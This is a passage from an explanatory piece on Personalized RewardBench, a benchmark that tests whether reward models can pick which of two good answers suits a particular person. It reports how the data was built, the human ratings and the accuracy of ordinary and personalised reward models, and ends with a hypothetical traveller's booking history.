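Developers can also try to fit a separate score for each user instead of a single score for many raters. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular person. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker needed from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met those needs and one that deliberately did not.

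Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. For how well the answers met the person's own needs, they gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

The best result in any of the three subjects was 75.94%. Most of the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person. Ordinary reward models aren't trained to use a person's history, and adding it to the input made them less accurate. Their scores therefore measure how often general taste happens to agree with what one person wants. Differences in general quality may also have helped the models slightly, because the unsuitable answers were rated a little lower. On the questions about society, for example, they averaged 4.30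 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the suitable answers.

Reward models designed for personalisation did no better. Five methods, all based on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored between about 49% and 68%, and one scored close to chance in every subject. But some of these methods are meant to learn from several questions by the same person, and the data contained only one question per person, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them.

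The comparison therefore can't show how accurate such a model would be after Alice had booked 50 trips with it. Her history would give the model much more to learn from, but it would still need to identify which choices reflected her own preferences, which her employer made for her, and which no longer apply now that she has a dog.
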